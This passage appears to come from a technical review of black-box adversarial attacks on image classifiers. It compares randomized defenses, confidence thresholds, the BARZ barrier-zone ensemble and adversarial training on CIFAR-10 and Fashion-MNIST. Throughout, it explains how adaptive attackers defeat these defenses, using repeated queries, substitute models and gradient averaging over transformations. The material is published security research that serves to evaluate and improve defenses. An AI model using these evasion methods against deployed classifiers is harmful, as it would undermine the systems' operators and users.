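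More noise works better if the network can tolerate it. Qin and colleagues briefly retrained that network on noisy images, which let them raise σ to 0.05, with clean accuracy falling from 96.6% to 92.4%. The tuned NES attack then failed on 51.6% of images. It still failed on 40.7% when the retrained network ran without noise, so most of the gain came from the retraining.

In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise to the values inside the network instead of to the image. They also analyze hard-label attacks such as RayS, which test a new direction by querying it at the best distance r found so far. If the boundary in that direction is at distance g, the correct class's score minus the highest other score is roughly proportional to g − r, plus noise. A much better direction will usually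 pass the test, but whether a slightly better one passes depends on chance. The noise should therefore slow the final refinements more than the early progress.

They tested SignFlip, a boundary attack that shrinks the change to the image and flips random signs in it. These are the accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10:

| Network | No defense | Noise on the image | Noise inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
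| ResNet-50 | 20.5% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| VGG19 | 6.4% | 86.0% | 76.5% |

The noise lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points. These figures resemble those for Xie's defense and Mul-Def, and they have the same weakness, because SignFlip treats every label as reliable. Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated queries only with score-based attacks, which became much more effective. Averaging ten repeats of each query, with 10,000 queries instead of 1,000, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy under the Square attack from 54.5% to 21.1% with noise inside the network, and from 52.9% to 13.3% with noise on the image.

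### Noise only near the boundary

Adding noise to every query lowers accuracy on clean images. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) proposes adding noise to the network's scores only when the highest score falls below a threshold θ. The service then returns the label with the highest noisy score. Ordinary images seldom have top scores this low, but a boundary attack has to submit images that do.

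On CIFAR-10, with noise of strength 0.1, this defense reduced the success rate of targeted HopSkipJump from 100% to 18% at θ = 0.5 and to 7% at θ = 0.7, with almost no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.3 reduced the success rate from 100% to 0% and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Aithal and Li also tested attackers with larger query budgets and different step sizes. Raising the budget from ten thousand to ten billion queries left HopSkipJump's success rate on CIFAR-10 between 0% and 4%. Extra queries do not help an attack that, like HopSkipJump, treats every label as true. An attacker who knew of the defense would instead submit the same image repeatedly and count the labels. If the two leading classes have scores of 0.45 and 0.40, noise of strength 0.1 on each reverses their order 36% of the time, so the direction estimate needs about 13 times as many queries. This multiple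 grows without limit as the two scores approach each other, but larger shifts would move more of the shifted copies away from such ties. The near-zero success rates therefore show that the defense stops standard attacks, but they do not show how well it would resist one like PopSkipJump.

### What randomness costs the attacker

Randomness increases the number of queries a boundary attack needs but does not block it, as long as the labels still depend on the image and the attacker can keep querying. For small noise on the input, the increase can be less than twofold if the attacker uses large shifts. By the calculation above, it is at most 16-fold for a four-network Mul-Def and at most 35-fold for eight networks. The PopSkipJump cases that needed the most queries suggest an increase of about 80-fold. The barrier-zone study tested no attack that corrects for random labels, so its figures of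 84%, 70% and 74% apply only to attackers who do not adapt.

Randomization has similar limits in defenses that alter the scores a service returns. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes one such defense and analyzes a version that chooses at random between a high and a low value, but advises against using that version because an adaptive attacker can defeat it. More extreme probabilities make the attack harder but do not remove the weakness. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also studies score defenses, but a defense built for scores may not protect hard labels.

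Whether needing more queries deters an attacker depends on how many the attack needed before the defense. At a limit of 1,800 requests per minute, a million queries take more than nine hours for a single image. Newer boundary attacks need far fewer queries. DPAttack averages 180, and even 16 times that number would take less than two minutes. But DPAttack assumes that the classifier always gives the same image the same label, so someone would first have to adapt it to noise, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with HopSkipJump.

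## Why randomized defenses fail against substitute models

A boundary attack needs thousands of classifier outputs for a single image, and wrong outputs can misdirect it. A substitute attack either spreads its queries over the whole training set (mixed) or makes none (pure), and then submits each finished adversarial example once. Randomizing the classifier's outputs therefore disrupts substitute attacks much less.

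### Learning from random labels

Suppose a randomized defense labels a certain image "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time. A mixed attacker who submits the image once may record it as a dog. But the substitute's training set contains many similar images, and the defense makes a fresh random choice for each. Among 100 such images, the share labeled "cat" will be 80%, give or take 4 percentage points. Among 10,000, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points.

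Training averages over these labels. If p is the substitute's score for "cat", then with the usual loss each "cat" label pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p, and each "dog" label pushes it down in proportion to p. The two pushes balance when

0.8 · (1 − p) = 0.2 · p,

which gives p = 0.8. The substitute therefore learns how often the target returns each label, and its own answer is the most frequent one, "cat".

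In principle, an attacker can learn more from random labels than from fixed ones. A target without randomness returns "cat" whether its score for that class is 0.55 or 0.99. A randomized target may often return "dog" in the first case and almost never in the second, so the label frequencies reveal some of the information in the hidden scores.

The averaging is imperfect because a network that trains on the same recorded labels 100 times can memorize some of the false ones. But the attacker only needs a model whose adversarial examples transfer to the target, not an exact copy of it.

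The trained substitute is deterministic, so its gradients are reliable. The attacker makes the adversarial image offline, and methods such as momentum-based attacks use the whole perturbation budget instead of stopping just past the decision boundary. The target's randomness matters only when the attacker submits the image. If the target mislabels that image on 95% of its random draws, the attack has a 95% chance of success.

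### Results for Xie's defense and Mul-Def

Mahmood and colleagues ran both substitute attacks on Xie's defense, which randomly resizes and pads each image, and on Mul-Def, which picks a network at random. The table gives the robust accuracy against the strongest of the six untargeted methods:

| Target | CIFAR-10, pure | CIFAR-10, mixed | Fashion-MNIST, pure | Fashion-MNIST, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
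| Undefended | 38.4% | 25.9% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Xie | 35.2% | 26.2% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Mul-Def, four networks | 36.0% | 37.3% | 51.7% | 35.0% |
| Mul-Def, eight networks | 38.4% | 39.7% | 49.5% | 37.7% |

On CIFAR-10, none of these defenses beats the undefended network under the pure attack, although their robust accuracy against boundary attacks is 70% to 84%. Because of its low clean accuracy, Xie's defense classifies 18.5% of all CIFAR-10 test images correctly under the mixed attack, compared with 24.0% for the undefended network.

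Mul-Def does better than no defense against the mixed attack, and against both attacks on Fashion-MNIST. The improvement may come mostly from training its networks on adversarial examples, and little from its random choice.

Comparing the two-network versions of the barrier-zone defense, one with a fixed pair and one that draws a new pair for each query, gives a cleaner test of randomness. On CIFAR-10, the random draw stopped most boundary attacks, but robust accuracy hardly changed against the pure attack (69.9% and 70.7%) and fell from 75.2% to 68.0% against the mixed attack. There is no sign that randomness helped against either the pure or the mixed attack, though the fall may be due to the choice of networks. The fixed pair uses the smallest and largest image sizes in the pool, so its networks may differ more than those in a random pair.

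### Does the mixed attack adapt to randomness?

Mahmood and colleagues say that Xie's defense and Mul-Def fail against mixed attacks because these "can adapt to the randomization". If that were the main reason, the mixed attack should improve on the pure attack by more on these defenses than on the undefended network. The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy each target loses when the attacker switches from the pure to the mixed attack:

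| Target | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Xie | 9.0 | 19.6 |
| Mul-Def, four networks | −1.3 | 16.7 |
| Mul-Def, eight networks | −1.3 | 11.8 |

The undefended network loses the most on both datasets. With 1,000 images per test, the gap between it and Xie's defense on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance, and with FGSM alone the two losses are almost equal (10.9 and 11.2 points). So the results give no evidence that the mixed attack is especially good at adapting to randomness, though they don't show that it is worse at this either.

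The pure attack's results are stronger evidence against the explanation. The attack never queries the target, so it cannot adapt to the target's responses, yet on CIFAR-10 it fooled Xie's defense slightly more often than the undefended network. It was also slightly stronger than the mixed attack against both versions of Mul-Def on that dataset, according to the study's appendix.

The mixed attack is still clearly the better choice against Xie's defense. Its advantage may again come partly from more images and longer training rather than from the target's labels. To test this, a researcher could train two substitutes on the same images, one with labels from the undefended network and one with labels from Xie's defense, and use each to attack the defense. If the second worked better, the defense's labels would have provided useful information about it, though perhaps only about how resizing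 affects the average answer.

### Errors that need no attack

A randomized target sometimes misclassifies an image by chance, and a test can wrongly count this as a successful attack. Suppose a defense classifies an image correctly on half of its draws. The image has a 50% chance of being included in the test as "correctly classified", and then a 50% chance of being misclassified during the test even if the attacker changes nothing.

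The C&W results suggest how common this is. C&W makes minimal changes to an image, and these seldom transfer. In the mixed attack on CIFAR-10, they fooled the undefended network only 1.4% of the time, but the four-network Mul-Def misclassified 6.8% of these examples and Xie's defense misclassified 16.3%. Chance probably accounts for most of the difference between the defended and undefended rates.

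*Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a randomized defense, argues that evaluators should average over many draws before declaring an attack successful. It describes 10 to 30 draws as typical in earlier work and finds that a stable result for its own defense requires about 150.

Results from the distribution classifier, a defense built on the same random resizing and padding as Xie's, suggest that chance errors don't explain why Xie's defense fails. The distribution classifier runs 50 or 100 random copies of each image through the network, and a second, small network chooses the label from the distribution of scores for each class. In *Beware the Black-Box*, this pooling raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to 83%, and the defense misclassified only 3.9% of the C&W examples.

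Pooling removed most of the chance errors but did not stop the attack. With the momentum method, the mixed attack reduced the distribution classifier's robust accuracy to 24.9% on CIFAR-10, about the same as Xie's defense and the undefended network, and to 10.0% on Fashion-MNIST. Under the pure attack, robust accuracy was 40.0% on CIFAR-10 and 37.7% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly higher than without a defense. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the defense uses the same convolutional layers as the undefended network and transforms the image only by resizing and padding. The adversarial change apparently survives these transformations in most of the copies, so the pooled answer is wrong too.

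### Averaging gradients over transformations

An attacker who knows what kind of random transformation the target uses can prepare for it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked randomized classifiers with a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of the gradient for one random draw, the attacker uses the average over all possible draws t:

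∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

Here f is the function the attacker wants to raise or lower, such as the loss. The equation says that the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, which makes the method easy to carry out:

1. Draw several random transformations of the kind the target uses.
2. Apply each to the current image and compute the gradient through both the transformation and the network.
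3. Average the gradients and take a step.
4. Repeat with fresh draws.

Suppose the gradients for two pixels under four random transformations are:

| Pixel | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| B | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

An attacker who used only the first draw would brighten both pixels. Using the average, the attacker would darken pixel B instead, which helps the attack under three of the four transformations.

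*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested random input transformations on a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. The transformations greatly weakened an ordinary iterated attack, with little loss of accuracy on clean images, but they no longer made the network more robust when the attacker averaged gradients over ten random draws. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) concludes more generally that defenses rarely benefit from randomness that has no principled role in their design.

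These were white-box attacks, but a black-box attacker can use the same method on a substitute. Against Xie's defense, the attacker would put random resizing and padding in front of the substitute and average over the random draws. This requires knowing the kind of transformation and roughly its range, but not which draw the target will make, and the averaging uses no queries to the target. Random transformations improve transfer in general, but here the attacker matches them to the defense. The attacks in the barrier-zone study don't do this, so its figures for Xie's defense may overstate how well the defense would resist an attacker who does.

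### Barrage of Random Transforms

Averaging works less well when there are too many possible transformations to sample well. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) uses this weakness to counter expectation over transformation. It has ten groups of transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise and color changes. For each image, it randomly chooses several, along with their order and settings. Choosing five of the ten groups in order allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 sequences, before counting the settings.

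Mahmood and colleagues tested versions that apply different numbers of transformations. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with the strongest method in the pure and mixed columns and C&W in the last column as a rough measure of chance errors:

| Transformations | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, pure | Robust accuracy, mixed | Robust accuracy, mixed with C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 92.8% | 38.4% | 25.9% | 98.6% |
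| 1 | 85.7% | 47.3% | 39.8% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 44.5% | 44.3% | 80.3% |
| 7 | 61.1% | 37.5% | 42.6% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 36.5% | 38.2% | 58.1% |

With ten transformations, the defense misclassifies more than half of the clean images. Even among images it has just classified correctly, it gets about 42% wrong after a tiny change. The strongest mixed attack raises this to 62%, an increase of about 20 points, compared with more than 70 on the undefended network. The transformations seem to weaken the attack, but they cause so many errors that the defender gains little. Under the mixed attack, the defense classifies 18.6% of all test images correctly with ten transformations and 34.1% with one, compared with 24.0% for the undefended network.

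In *Beware the Black-Box*, the undefended network had a robust accuracy of 79.3% against a mixed attacker with 1% of the training images, while the ten-transformation version had only 46.8%. Giving the attacker all the training images lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 53 points but the ten-transformation version's by only 9, because most of that version's errors did not depend on the quality of the attack.

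The defense worked better on Fashion-MNIST. Two of the groups need color, so the largest version applies eight transformations. With four transformations, clean accuracy was 82.9%. Robust accuracy rose from 35.1% without a defense to 50.0% against the pure attack, and from 11.1% to 38.4% against the mixed attack, which still succeeded on more than 60% of images.

BaRT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is poor partly because the images are small. Its inventors designed it for ImageNet photographs, which usually have about 50,000 pixels, while a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 and can lose less detail before it becomes unrecognizable. Mahmood and colleagues also had to rebuild the defense without the original code, although its inventors advised them. Their first attempt, retraining an existing network on transformed images, gave a clean accuracy of only 62.7%. Training from scratch raised this to 70.5%.

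BaRT has no boundary results in the study because the runs would have taken weeks. Its randomness would probably disrupt an ordinary boundary attack, as randomness does for Xie's defense, but the missing result is not evidence that BaRT resists the attack. The study's summary chart ranks each defense by its worst result over all 14 attacks, except that BaRT's rank is based on only the 12 substitute attacks.

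### Later attacks on random transformations

BaRT's original white-box evaluation combined expectation over transformation with trained approximations for transformations that have no useful gradient. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that these approximations made the attack much too weak. They rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it classified 88.1% of clean images correctly. They then attacked it with ε = 16/255 and three ways of computing the gradient:

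| Gradient through the transformations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Trained approximations for most transformations | 52.3% |
| Treat every transformation as if it did nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, approximations elsewhere | 25.2% |

Ignoring the transformations worked better than approximating them. One likely reason is that each pixel in the approximating network's output depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while cropping can move parts of the image much farther.

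Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defense of this type. They used only transformations with exact gradients and tuned the settings automatically to maximize robustness. Ordinary expectation over transformation reduced its accuracy on Imagenette only from 89.0% to 70.8%. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks designed for deterministic networks, reduced it only to 85.5%. One reason is that AutoAttack usually stops at the first misclassification, which may happen by chance when the target is randomized.

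They attributed the weakness of these attacks to gradients that vary too much from draw to draw, and made three changes:

1. Average the network's raw class scores over the draws first, then raise the highest wrong score relative to the correct one. Ordinary expectation over transformation computes a separate loss for each draw.
2. Give more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, a technique from research on transfer.
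3. Combine several running sums of past gradients that fade at different rates.

The new attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%. With the third change alone, accuracy fell to 23%, and with the first two but no momentum, it fell to 51%. The technique from transfer research fits because Sitawarin and colleagues view a randomized defense as a very large collection of networks. The attacker makes an example using the networks sampled so far and hopes it will transfer to the next one drawn. An attacker with a substitute faces the same problem, and the substitute also differs from the target. This attacker could run the new attack offline, but the 6.3% comes from a white-box test and doesn't measure how well the examples would transfer.

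On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the new attack reduced the tuned defense's accuracy from 81.1% to 29.9%, only slightly lower than the 33.8% under the ordinary attack. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites 29% on CIFAR-10 as evidence that BaRT is one of the few defenses to retain some robustness against tailored attacks, but that number appears to come from this tuned defense rather than from BaRT itself. It is also well below the 45.3% and 46.9% that Sitawarin and colleagues report for two adversarially trained networks that use no randomness.

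## Secret transformations, voting and refusing to answer

Randomized defenses fail against substitute models because a single perturbation can fool the target on most of its random draws. The barrier-zone defense, BARZ, tries to prevent this by giving each of several networks a different version of the image and returning a label only if they all agree. Mahmood and colleagues first proposed it in 2019 under the name BUZz.

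### How BARZ works

The defender builds and uses BARZ as follows:

1. Give each network its own resizing and its own fixed random transformation of the pixel values, and keep both secret.
2. Train each network on ordinary training images after applying that network's transformation to them.
3. For each query, apply every transformation to the image and run every network.
4. Return the label if all the networks give the same one, and the null label (⊥) otherwise.

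The number after "BARZ" is how many networks the defense uses. BARZ-2 keeps images at 32 × 32 pixels for one network and enlarges them to 104 × 104 for the other. BARZ-8 uses eight sizes from 32 to 104, and BARZ-4 uses four of those.

The random transformation has the form Ax + b, where the matrix A mixes pixel values and b adds a fixed offset. If the attacker adds a perturbation η to the image x, a network receives

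A(x + η) + b = (Ax + b) + Aη

so A changes the perturbation but b does not. On Fashion-MNIST, A is random and turns each pixel into a mixture of the pixels in its row. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues found that a random A hurt clean accuracy too much, so they left it out and used only an offset, which changes about a third of the pixels. The perturbation therefore reaches the 32-pixel network unaltered, and only the resizing alters it for the others. The offset may still help, because a network trained on offset images can develop different decision boundaries.

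### One perturbation for every network

Let Cⱼ be the j-th network together with its transformation. An untargeted attack on m networks succeeds only if some wrong label w satisfies

C₁(x + η) = C₂(x + η) = … = Cₘ(x + η) = w

with every entry of η within ε. Fooling most of the networks is not enough, and neither is fooling all of them into different labels.

How much this helps depends on how often the networks make the same mistakes. Suppose a perturbation fools each of two networks on 60% of images, and there are nine wrong labels. If the errors are independent and every wrong label is equally likely, the perturbation fools both networks on 36% of images, but they give the same wrong label on only a ninth of those, or 4%. Now suppose the errors transfer, so that when the first network is fooled, the second gives the same wrong label 80% of the time, a different wrong label 5%, and the correct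 label 15%.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Errors that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong label (attack succeeds) | 4% | 48% |
| Correct label from both | 16% | 31% |
| Null label | 80% | 21% |

BARZ falls between these cases. The study also tested one network behind one secret transformation, which gives a rough error rate for each member of the group. The next table compares what independent errors would produce on CIFAR-10 with the measured results for the strongest pure attack:

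| Networks | Clean accuracy, if independent | Clean accuracy, measured | Attack success, if independent | Attack success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 90.9% | – | 55.4% |
| 2 | 83% | 85.1% | 3% | 30.1% |
| 4 | 68% | 81.1% | about 0 | 16.5% |
| 8 | 47% | 75.7% | about 0 | 10.8% |

Adding networks makes the attack much less successful, but the reduction is far smaller than it would be if the networks' errors were independent. The overlap in errors also helps the defender, because the networks tend to fail on the same difficult clean images, so requiring eight of them to agree lowers accuracy much less than it otherwise would.

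### What each part contributes

Several simpler defenses in the study use only some of BARZ's parts. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy against the strongest untargeted attack of each kind:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Pure | Mixed | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.8% | 38.4% | 25.9% | 0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 90.4% | 53.5% | 52.3% | 0% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 84.7% | 71.8% | 77.3% | 0% |
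| Threshold 0.99 | 78.8% | 83.1% | 89.2% | 0% |
| Mixed architectures (Liu) | 85.3% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity (ADP) | 94.3% | 38.5% | 14.7% | 0% |
| One secret transformation (Guo) | 90.9% | 44.6% | 44.5% | 0% |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% | 61.7% | 57.8% | not tested |
| BARZ-2 | 85.1% | 69.9% | 75.2% | 0% |
| BARZ-4 | 81.1% | 83.5% | 88.3% | 16% |
| BARZ-8 | 75.7% | 89.2% | 92.6% | 39% |
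| BARZ-8R6 | 77.7% | 86.5% | 89.8% | 87% |

BARZ-8R6 picks six of the eight networks at random for each query and requires those six to agree.

**Confidence threshold.** A single ordinary network can refuse to answer when its top score is low. This requires no retraining, and against substitute attacks on CIFAR-10 it nearly matches BARZ. Under the mixed attack, a threshold of 0.99 leaves 70.3% of all test images safe from a wrong label, compared with 70.1% for BARZ-8. On Fashion-MNIST, the threshold leaves 42% safe and BARZ-8 leaves 70%, so the eight networks do help there. The first BUZz paper warns that an attacker could beat a threshold by making examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

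The Liu defense, named after the first author of a 2017 study of transfer, requires a VGG16 and a ResNet56 to agree and uses no image transformations. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that using different architectures alone does not yield security. But the Liu defense raises robust accuracy against the pure attack by 26.5 points, compared with 31.5 for BARZ-2, which has almost the same clean accuracy. Most of BARZ-2's gain against that attack could therefore come from the agreement rule. The secret transformations seem to matter more against the mixed attack, where BARZ-2 leads the Liu defense by 12.4 points.

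**Diversity training.** ADP trains several networks together and penalizes them for spreading their scores over the wrong classes in similar ways. For a picture of a cat, one network might give its remaining score to "dog" and another to "truck". The defense averages the networks' scores and always returns a label. ADP does not help against the pure attack and makes the mixed attack more successful. Networks that disagree about wrong classes might work better under a rule that refuses to answer when they disagree, but the study did not test this combination.

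The Guo defense, based on an earlier proposal to hide the choice of image transformation, is BARZ with one network and one secret transformation. Against the pure attack, it gains only 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 but 25.9 on Fashion-MNIST, where the transformation also mixes pixels. This difference fits the algebra above, though the two tests also use different images and networks.

**Statistical detection.** The Odds are Odd adds random noise to many copies of an image and measures how the raw class scores change. If noise raises another class's score too much relative to the predicted class, the defense flags the image. Mahmood and colleagues used 256 copies per image and set the thresholds with adversarial examples from PGD, so the test may miss examples that react differently to noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the defense had a robust accuracy of 13.5% against the mixed attack, only 2.4 points higher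 than with no defense, and it lowered clean accuracy from 93.6% to 75.5%.

### How refusals affect attackers

If a defense can refuse to answer, a pure attacker has to push an image past the uncertain region and into a wrong class. Attacks that make minimal changes, such as C&W, are poorly suited to this. Against BARZ-8, C&W succeeded on 0.2% of CIFAR-10 images in the pure attack and on none in the mixed attack.

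Refusals can also weaken the mixed attacker's substitute, as Mahmood and colleagues suggest, because the published attack discards every image that gets a null label. The CIFAR-10 results partly support this. Switching from the pure to the mixed attack lowers the undefended network's robust accuracy by 12.5 points, but robust accuracy rises by 3 to 5 points for the three BARZ versions with fixed networks and by about 6 points with the two stricter thresholds.

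But refusals cannot be the whole explanation, because the Guo defense never refuses an image and the mixed attack was hardly better than the pure one against it either. On Fashion-MNIST, the mixed attack was 12 points stronger than the pure one against the 0.99 threshold and 9.5 points stronger against BARZ-2, even though both defenses refuse images.

A mixed attacker can choose the pure attack, so BARZ-8's robust accuracy against that attacker is at most 89.2%, not 92.6%. The first BUZz paper states that the pure attack is never stronger than the mixed one, but its CIFAR-10 results contradict this. With four networks, robust accuracy was 84% under the pure attack and 86% under the mixed attack. With eight, it was 90% and 93%.

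A boundary attacker treats a null label, like a correct label, as a failed query. But a null label from BARZ also shows that at least one network has changed its answer, so the image has left the region where all networks are correct. An attack designed for BARZ could, in principle, use this to find promising directions sooner.

### The attack that the first paper left out

Mahmood and colleagues left boundary attacks out of the first paper because they considered them weaker than pure ones, yet they gave their mixed attacker unlimited queries. They acknowledge in the appendix that an attacker with unlimited access who can scan the boundaries between regions would achieve the best possible success rate.

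When the barrier-zone study ran the missing tests, BARZ-2 fell to 0% on CIFAR-10.

A simple model explains why a defense can resist substitute attacks and still fail here. Let rⱼ(d) be the distance at which network j starts to give a certain wrong label as the attacker moves the image in direction d. BARZ gives that label only once the last network does, at a distance of

R(d) = max over j of rⱼ(d)

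BARZ returns ⊥ in the barrier zone, the gap between the first network's boundary and the last one's. This assumes that a network, once fooled, keeps giving the same wrong label farther out.

Suppose there are two networks and three possible directions, with ε = 0.05:

| Direction | Network 1 | Network 2 | BARZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| B | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| C | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

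An attacker whose substitute resembles network 1 will try direction A, where the attack fails because network 2 is not fooled until 0.080. A boundary attacker measures the last column directly and can find direction C. The barrier has to be wide in every direction to stop a boundary attacker, but only in the directions found with the substitute to stop a pure or mixed attacker.

The study illustrates the barrier zones with maps of the region around one CIFAR-10 image. The zones grow visibly as networks are added, but each map shows only two of 3,072 directions, one based on the networks' average gradient and the other random. The map for BARZ-2 also shows a barrier zone, yet HopSkipJump still crossed such zones on every image.

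More networks do make the barrier harder to cross, even without randomness:

| Version | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10, RayS | Fashion-MNIST, HopSkipJump | Fashion-MNIST, RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARZ-2 | 0% | 4% | 10% | 61% |
| BARZ-4 | 16% | 27% | 53% | 93% |
| BARZ-8 | 39% | 60% | 89% | 100% |
| BARZ-8R6 | 99% | 87% | 100% | 92% |

BARZ-8's 89% on Fashion-MNIST is the best evidence for barrier zones, because this version gives fixed answers and misleading labels cannot explain the result.

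But the attack may instead have failed because it never found a starting point. HopSkipJump normally starts from a noisy image that gets a wrong label, and eight networks may seldom agree on a label for such an image. A failed start would count as robustness in the test, although an attacker could start from a clean image of another class.

RayS may have had this problem with the confidence thresholds. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against RayS rose from 12% at a threshold of 0.7 to 100% at 0.95. HopSkipJump fooled the same network on every image, so adversarial examples within the budget existed and RayS failed to find them.

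### Polling networks at random

BARZ-8R6 can answer a query with any of 28 groups of six networks. Near the outer edge of the barrier zone, some groups agree on the wrong label and others do not, so the same image can get a wrong label on one query and ⊥ on the next. This disrupts HopSkipJump's direction estimates. On CIFAR-10, the lower of the two boundary figures rises from 39% for BARZ-8 to 87% for BARZ-8R6. Robust accuracy against each substitute attack falls by about 3 points, because only six networks have to agree.

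Mahmood and colleagues published these results in December 2021 without testing a boundary attack that corrects for noise, such as PopSkipJump. Such an attack should do much better against BARZ-8R6. If seven networks give the wrong label and the eighth does not, the eighth is in the group on 75% of queries, and each of those queries returns something other than the wrong label. The chance that four queries all leave it out is only 0.4% (0.25⁴). As with Mul-Def, an attacker can therefore repeat each query, here up to four times, and search almost as if all eight networks had answered.

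That turns the problem back into an attack on BARZ-8, where HopSkipJump found adversarial examples for about 46% of the whole test set. These images make up 59% of those that BARZ-8R6 classifies correctly. By this estimate, BARZ-8R6's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most about 41%, not 87%, against an attacker who can make about four times as many queries. That would eliminate, on CIFAR-10, the lead of over 30 points that Mahmood and colleagues claim over the next best defense.

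### Lost accuracy and refused images

BARZ-8 correctly labels 75.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 17.1 percentage points less than the undefended network. Using fewer networks reduces this loss of accuracy. Against substitute attacks on CIFAR-10, BARZ-4 does better than BARZ-8 on the study's δ measure, which combines clean and robust accuracy.

The defense also takes much more computation. If the work for each network is proportional to the number of pixels, BARZ-8 needs about 40 times as much as a single network with 32×32 inputs.

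BARZ-8 probably gives a null label to many of the clean images it fails to label correctly. This may be acceptable if a person can check those images, but an automated system that needs an immediate answer cannot wait for that check. The study does not separate robust accuracy into correct labels and refusals, so it is unclear how often BARZ still labels an attacked image correctly.

Refusals give attackers another goal, which is to make the service stop answering. This requires fooling only one network, which becomes easier as the defender adds more. If a perturbation fools each of eight networks on 20% of images and the errors are independent, at least one network fails on 83% of images. Mahmood and colleagues mention a related attack, flooding the system with legitimate images that it marks as adversarial, but leave it to future work.

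### How much depends on secrecy

Mahmood and colleagues argue in the first paper that BUZz's security "is not derived from keeping the image transformations private", because an attacker who knew the transformations would still have to cross the barrier zones. That is plausible for zones that are wide in every direction, but they did not test it, since the substitute in their tests was trained without any secret transformation.

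They also argue that there are too many possible transformations for an attacker to train a substitute for each, but an attacker may not need to. On CIFAR-10, the resizing options are public, and the secret offset leaves the perturbation unchanged. The attacker could train eight substitutes, one for each published size, using offsets the attacker chooses, and look for one perturbation that fools all of them. The first paper proposes studying attacks that use a small set of representative transformations, but does not test such an attack.

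The same paper reports that drawing new secret transformations changed the results by only about 1 percentage point, which suggests that the defense doesn't depend much on which transformations are drawn. This result doesn't show whether adversarial examples transfer from one draw to another, which matters to an attacker who has to guess the transformations.

The study's attacker uses a single shallow substitute and no resizing. Newer transfer attacks average over random transformations or combine several substitutes, which addresses the obstacle that BARZ creates. BARZ's figures for pure and mixed attacks are therefore especially likely to overstate its strength.

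Other researchers can test this directly because the project's code page, *Code corresponding to the Barrier Zone (BARZ) defense paper*, offers the trained CIFAR-10 networks for download. A defender who wants secrecy therefore has to train new ones. According to the page, the current code will not reproduce the published numbers exactly, because it trains the networks with different settings, selects test images differently, and generates the mixed attacker's extra images with FGSM instead of the Jacobian method.

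## Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. It aims to move the decision boundary so far from ordinary images that no change within the budget can reach it. It doesn't need a secret, a random choice or a null label.

### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a small average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

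min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. The defender repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on the current network to find a change to each image that raises the loss as much as possible.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

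With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

A simple linear classifier shows what this does to the boundary. Let the margin be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and suppose that brightening pixel i by one unit changes the margin by wᵢ. The attacker's best move is to shift every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the wᵢ. Here are two such classifiers at ε = 0.05:

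| Classifier | Clean margin | Sum of sizes of wᵢ | Margin under attack | Distance to boundary, per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | −0.4 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.4 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favors A because it is more confident on the clean image, while adversarial training favors B because its boundary lies beyond the perturbation budget. B's smaller clean margin also hints at a drawback of adversarial training, since a classifier that gives up sensitive features will get more ordinary images wrong.

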